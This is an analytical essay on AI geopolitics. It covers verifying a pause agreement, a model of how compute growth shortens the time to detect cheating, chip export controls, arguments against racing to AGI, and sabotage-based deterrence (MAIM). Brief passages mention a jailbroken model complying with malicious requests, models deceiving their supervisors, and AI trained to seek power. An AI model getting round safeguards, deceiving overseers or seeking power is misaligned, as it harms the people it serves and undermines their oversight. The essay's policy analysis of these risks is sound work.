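The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers some hope. It eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles that were too mobile for satellites to track. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a missile factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

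The neutral data centre would make inspecting a training run less revealing, as the sensor did for inspecting a missile. States could also make inspections less revealing by keeping military computing out of commercial data centres, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Coe and Vaynman add that an outside monitor could report only whether a country was complying, provided that neither side could bribe or infiltrate the monitor. Better satellites and other sensors would reduce the need for inspectors.

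Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries and show that leaders worried about exposure. It is harder to show that this worry was decisive. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because its political leaders had stopped believing the military's objections, so a technical solution alone may not have been enough. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can make rivals more willing to sign.

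### How growing compute weakens an agreement

Even with good monitoring, a country needs time to detect a violation and then to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time it would have. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research, but either might secretly break the agreement.

The follower progresses through its "own research", which is what it discovers with its own people and compute, and through "diffusion", which is what it gains from the leader's work, for instance through publications, distillation or theft. In the model, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

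A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it would have less left to copy as it closed the gap. At first it would get 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, but it would have to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

Those 12 months set the leader's response window, the time it has to act after a breakout begins and before the breakout becomes decisive. If the leader needs a month to restart its own programme, it has 11 months to discover the breakout.

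During a pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research. The follower could therefore do research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. If it kept its promise for two years and then broke it, it would catch up in 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models would look the same as on the first day of the pause, but the leader would have less than half as much time to respond.

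#### When the agreement fails

A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive, because inspectors have to find a violation sooner. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, so the agreement gains each country 1.5 before monitoring costs. A country that breaks the agreement undetected gets 3.2, but if its rival catches it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.0.

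A potential cheat breaks even when its chance of being caught is about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. The monitoring has to reach that 32 percent within the response window. Its cost for each country rises as follows:

| Month of the pause | Months a follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
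| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than keep up a monitored pause.

Even before then, deterrence does not guarantee safety, because a breakout at the break-even point would still go undetected about 68 percent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of detection at the start of the pause would, by Gan's formula, face a cost of about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Monitoring would have to become much cheaper to satisfy such a government.

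#### Making it last longer

If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, cooperation can last until month 25.5. The extra safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe while both sides comply, so each has more to lose by breaking the agreement. Shared alignment research could therefore help sustain an agreement as well as being a reason to make one.

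In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, cooperation fails at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, after which too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart after an alarm, cooperation fails at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

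Plan A calls for a 60-month pause. Over that longer period, Gan's equations imply that cheaper monitoring would support the agreement until about month 36 on its own, and until about month 42 if combined with matched safety research. On these assumptions, Plan A would break down well before its planned restart.

Limits on new chips would change this, because the window stops shrinking if compute stops growing. Plan A would let a country destroy its rival's new chips, which would serve a similar purpose. But it would also have the countries share research, which would make them more alike, and Gan finds that similar rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months at the start. An agreement between them would fail immediately unless monitoring cost about half as much as in the main example.

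#### How much depends on the assumptions

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs, the monitoring cost, the rate of compute growth and the leader's own 12-month limit for breaking out undetected. Gan calls the resulting dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last.

The results depend heavily on the assumed risks. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent in a race and 10 percent in a joint pause. When Gan uses the much higher risk of racing from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. Cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, cooperation fails almost immediately because the lower danger gives countries less reason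 to cooperate.

Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind a cheating follower but still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains little by cheating. The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. Including that danger could make an agreement fail sooner.

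The main conclusion is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute keeps growing, a country can't judge its safety by the size of its lead, and monitoring that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow by the third. Negotiators could plan for this by shortening the detection deadline each year, limiting new chips or agreeing to an earlier restart.

A short pause might still be worthwhile. In Gan's simulations, a one-year pause that both countries keep reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a two-year pause to 7 percent. Those figures assume that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79 percent.

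### What governments must do early

Some developments that would make an agreement impossible to verify may happen before anyone decides to negotiate one. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and asks whether they could undo each one. Governments could reverse a refusal to accept inspections, but recovering chips that had spread to thousands of small owners would be much harder, and making researchers forget a more efficient training method would be almost impossible.

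Barnett cites estimates that improvements in such methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today uses a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft. Developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest.

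A country that deleted every copy of a dangerous model couldn't prove it to a rival. Training produces many copies of the weights on different machines, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every cluster able to run the model, not just those able to train one.

Barnett recommends several measures that governments could take without slowing AI now:

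- They should find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, so that new chips are easy to count.
- They should pay for research on monitoring devices that can withstand attacks by a state.
- They should require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who speak up.

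The second recommendation could backfire. Export controls on chipmaking equipment slow the spread of factories, but they give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for Americans to monitor. Chip companies would also lose sales if small buyers had to rent.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of these developments, so Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear evidence of danger. MIRI favours a halt, but a government that wanted only to slow AI down, or to require certain safety methods, would need most of the same information. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their largest AI data centres are. That would expose few secrets, since satellites can already find most of these sites, and each side could check the other's declaration against what it already knew.

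## Keeping a lead or deterring a rival instead of agreeing

The tools for verifying a pause may take years to develop, and the United States and China may never agree to one. Some strategists therefore look for alternatives to a treaty. The United States could try to get far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, or each country could threaten to disable any project that seems about to give the other control of superintelligence.

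### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for a longer lead. The company expects AI that transforms economies and armies to exist by 2028. It argues that the countries that build such systems first will shape the rules for them, and that democracies should get there first. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking, and better AI could let it automate repression that now takes many people.

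In Anthropic's view, Chinese laboratories have the talent to keep up but not the chips. They have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies close off these routes, Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the four to eight months in most 2026 estimates. It recommends three measures:

- Governments should tighten controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and the use of foreign data centres, and spend more on enforcement.
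- They should punish distillation, make clear that it is illegal, and help American companies share information about it.
- They should promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic claims that a longer American lead would also be good for safety. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are level or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is well ahead.

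The formal models support the first claim. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that doubles its lead also doubles its safety level, until it reaches full safety. Anthropic's own evidence, however, is mostly about the safety of Chinese laboratories and their models. The company reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they don't show that a close race caused the difference or that American models are better aligned.

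### How chip controls are supposed to work

Developers need advanced chips to train models, run the experiments that improve their methods, and serve customers. Export controls aim to limit all three. Anthropic expects the effect to grow over time, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

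US rules on chip exports have changed repeatedly. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In January 2026 the United States began judging applications to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply, according to another law firm, Baker McKenzie.

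These rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a company in Southeast Asia could buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way.

The US Commerce Department addressed the gap in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Because the rule controls the chips, it avoids the question that made the order against Fable 5 legally doubtful, which was whether remote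 access is an export.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, so data centres may have some time to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes such rules itself, but its announcement (BIS, 2026) credits this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so it was restricting China's compute and negotiating with China in the same week.

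It is too early to see the rule's effect on Chinese models, apart from the release delays that Moonshot expects and Z.ai reportedly faces. Anthropic adds that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name chips as a chief constraint. One called the impact of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy more chips, so they have some reason to exaggerate.

Gan's model of a follower six months behind gives a rough idea of how much time such measures could buy. Chip controls would slow the follower's own research, and action against distillation would reduce what it learns from the leader. Gan finds that either kind of cut lengthens the catch-up time, and the paper's equations give these approximate figures:

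| Change to the follower | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Half as much diffusion from the leader | 15 |
| A quarter of the compute | 16 |
| Both | 20 |

Controlling both chips and distillation would give the leader about eight more months. This estimate rests on assumed inputs, but it suggests that controlling only one would achieve much less.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

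The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing by winning by a wider margin. Real countries and companies do benefit from a wider margin, which gives them a reason to keep their lead rather than use it for safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, a large lead brings the United States customers around the world, better cyber defences, more influence over global rules and leverage with Beijing. American models in that scenario are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so American developers are not using it to slow down.

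A national lead also doesn't reduce competition between companies in the leading country. Anthropic expects the few laboratories at the frontier in 2028 to all be American. In its safety policy, it promises to delay certain dangerous models if no competitor is close, and OpenAI counts as a competitor. If China were two years behind Anthropic but OpenAI were only two weeks behind, the promise would not apply.

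The government could solve this problem by making every American developer slow down, but having a lead doesn't guarantee that the government will do so. In May, President Trump treated the existing lead as a reason to call off the signing of the voluntary testing order, and a government could treat a larger lead the same way.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier plan to "cash in" a lead has the same weakness. Rendall and colleagues add that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. They also say that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

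A leading country might give up part of its lead out of self-interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries are also competing over the long run for the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that manages risk well gains an advantage. But this would persuade a government only if it valued those later benefits more than an immediate gain over its rival. A law passed in advance would be more dependable. It could, for example, lengthen mandatory testing whenever the measured lead exceeded a year. *2028* doesn't propose anything like this, although Amodei's later calls for pacing go some way towards it.

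The leader would also have to choose carefully when to slow down. In one of Gan's examples, the follower keeps racing while the leader's government caps the risk its own developers may run each month. The cap makes a catastrophe in the leader's own projects less likely but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader mainly towards the end, when the follower can build very capable models of its own and catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period would probably be safer.

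### What the controls tell China

Chip controls might persuade Beijing that it is in a race and must build its own chip supply. Anthropic responds only to the concern about supply, noting that China began Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the controls and still makes few advanced chips. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei's chip output will provide only 4 percent as much computing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

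This is good evidence that the controls didn't start China's push for self-sufficiency and that China is far from achieving it. But the controls may still have made Beijing more determined. Anthropic also doesn't discuss how Chinese officials might react to an American plan to stay one or two years ahead. If they now want AI mainly for factories and services, as the public evidence suggests, such a plan could give them a reason to pursue superintelligence as well.

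### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then change two of them. The numbers show only which outcomes a state prefers, and higher is better:

| Outcome for a state | Supporters' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
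|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change lowers the value of a race between the two states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even perfect alignment research would leave other dangers, such as preventive war or a small group using obedient AI to seize power. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, institutions and diplomacy, which can't speed up as much as technology can.

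They also argue that racing makes safety research itself less useful. Using a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they compare the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Tests can show that the developer is about to build an AI more capable than it can handle safely, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. Racing also gives researchers less time with each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study a model, or to use it for safety research, before a better one replaces it.

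The second change lowers the value of winning. AI might bring military dominance only to a country many generations ahead, and rivals can prevent such a gap by stealing or copying models. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could open a large gap, but it would also increase the risk that nobody controls the result.

With the final payoffs, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still equally good if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. A state that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would therefore have no reason to hold back. Their case depends on their next claim, that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race whenever this state does, racing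 is worth 1 and holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back. Restraint is then better if that chance is above one in three.

They also mention in a footnote that a catastrophe might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the value of both states racing could fall below 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Anthropic agrees with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that a close race is bad for safety. Their doubts about a decisive victory don't weaken Anthropic's argument much, because Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. The main disagreement is about how China will respond. If China will push for the frontier whatever the United States does, a longer lead offers more time than an even race. But trying to secure that lead could start the race Anthropic wants to avoid if China's plans depend on American behaviour.

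Chip controls are easier to defend than an all-out American sprint because they can lengthen the American lead without any American developer cutting its testing. But they make an agreement harder to reach, and the extra time helps alignment only if somebody uses it for alignment work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence tries to stop a race without relying on either side's goodwill. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate all others, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage a project that seemed close to success. If each side expects sabotage, neither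 should start such a project.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They see MAIM as a way to avoid the worst outcomes for some years while states build a more stable system based on verification.

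#### Seeing a rival's project

To deter a rival, a state has to know what the rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in 2025. Development may also be too fast or too scattered to follow, and a spy sent to watch a project could steal its methods. Deterrence fails if a state misses a real breakthrough, and a state that mistakes a new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence might attack for no reason.

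Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They would use the threat of sabotage to press rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't yet see. Espionage could provide some initial visibility, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories remarkably lax. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so the United States might see less of China's work than China sees of American work.

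#### Recognising the red line

Each side also needs to know which activity would provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans, as the threshold. MIRI objects that this threshold comes very late and leaves little room for error. A state could also approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes the same point.

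This objection has become stronger since 2025. AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and a foreign intelligence agency would find it hard to tell when people had stopped directing the research.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which attacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. They also point out that most projections put months or years between recursion and superintelligence. But an attack on American infrastructure would at least be easy to recognize, while recursion might look much like ordinary AI development.

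MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute needed for frontier development. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would also mean giving up, or at least delaying, many of AI's benefits. MIRI accepts this because it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

#### Disabling the project

The threat must be strong enough to change the rival's decision. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage stops it 70 percent of the time and does the rival no other harm, the project is still worth starting, since its expected net value is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to deter the rival, or more than 98 percent if superintelligence were worth 1,000.

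MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable, and expects it to cause delays rather than permanent failure. It reports that sabotage was common in two sets of strategy exercises but never halted AI development in the sessions its author had seen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, so deterrence can only be temporary.

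Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival sabotages, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and reply that the threat of sabotage still helps even if it only slows the project down. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to delay superintelligence, but it is a weaker claim than that sabotage can prevent it.

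#### Controlling escalation

A state could threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project, but that would make war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might not believe its threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if both governments already believe in it. A government that sees AI training as ordinary business would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

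Hendrycks and Khoja recommend graduated responses, regular talks about red lines, and verification. They regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for dominance, which they see as the real aggression. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether nuclear escalation is more likely under deterrence or in a race, and think deterrence deserves more study. The critics have the stronger arguments about whether MAIM would be stable. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states might try sabotage even if nobody adopts the theory, so rules for avoiding mistakes would be useful.

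### What each strategy would give the testers

Researchers at the RAND Corporation have suggested relying on resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers feared a surprise attack less once they could survive one. A country that could withstand a rival reaching AGI first would have less reason to rush. In *Racing to the Precipice*'s terms, resilience lowers enmity because a rival's win would do less harm. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

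The strategies would affect alignment oversight differently:

| | Time | Transparency | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lead | Perhaps a year or more, if the leader uses it for safety | More secrecy is likely, to protect the lead | Leverage for the leader, but more distrust in China |
| Deterrence | Some delay while both sides believe the threats | Rivals need to see each other's projects but have reasons to hide them | Pressure to accept inspections, with a risk of conflict |
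| Resilience | Less reason to hurry, but no required delay | Little direct effect | Compatible with talks, since it threatens nobody |

The transparency that deterrence needs would help alignment testers only to a limited extent. An intelligence agency wants to know how capable a rival's AI is and how fast it is improving. Alignment researchers also need to know whether the model deceives its supervisors and how its training rewarded it, but a government doesn't need those details to decide whether to act.

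Deterrence could also make misaligned models more likely or more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might train AI to prevail over a powerful enemy, which could encourage it to seek power, though they concede that states might train AI this way anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting projects so heavily that a rival would see it as escalation, but heavy protection also helps to contain a misaligned model.

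A country would have trouble pursuing both a longer lead and deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Anthropic hopes the United States will have a lead of up to two years in 2028 that is still growing, and it expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. Under MAIM, such an advantage would give China a reason to attack.
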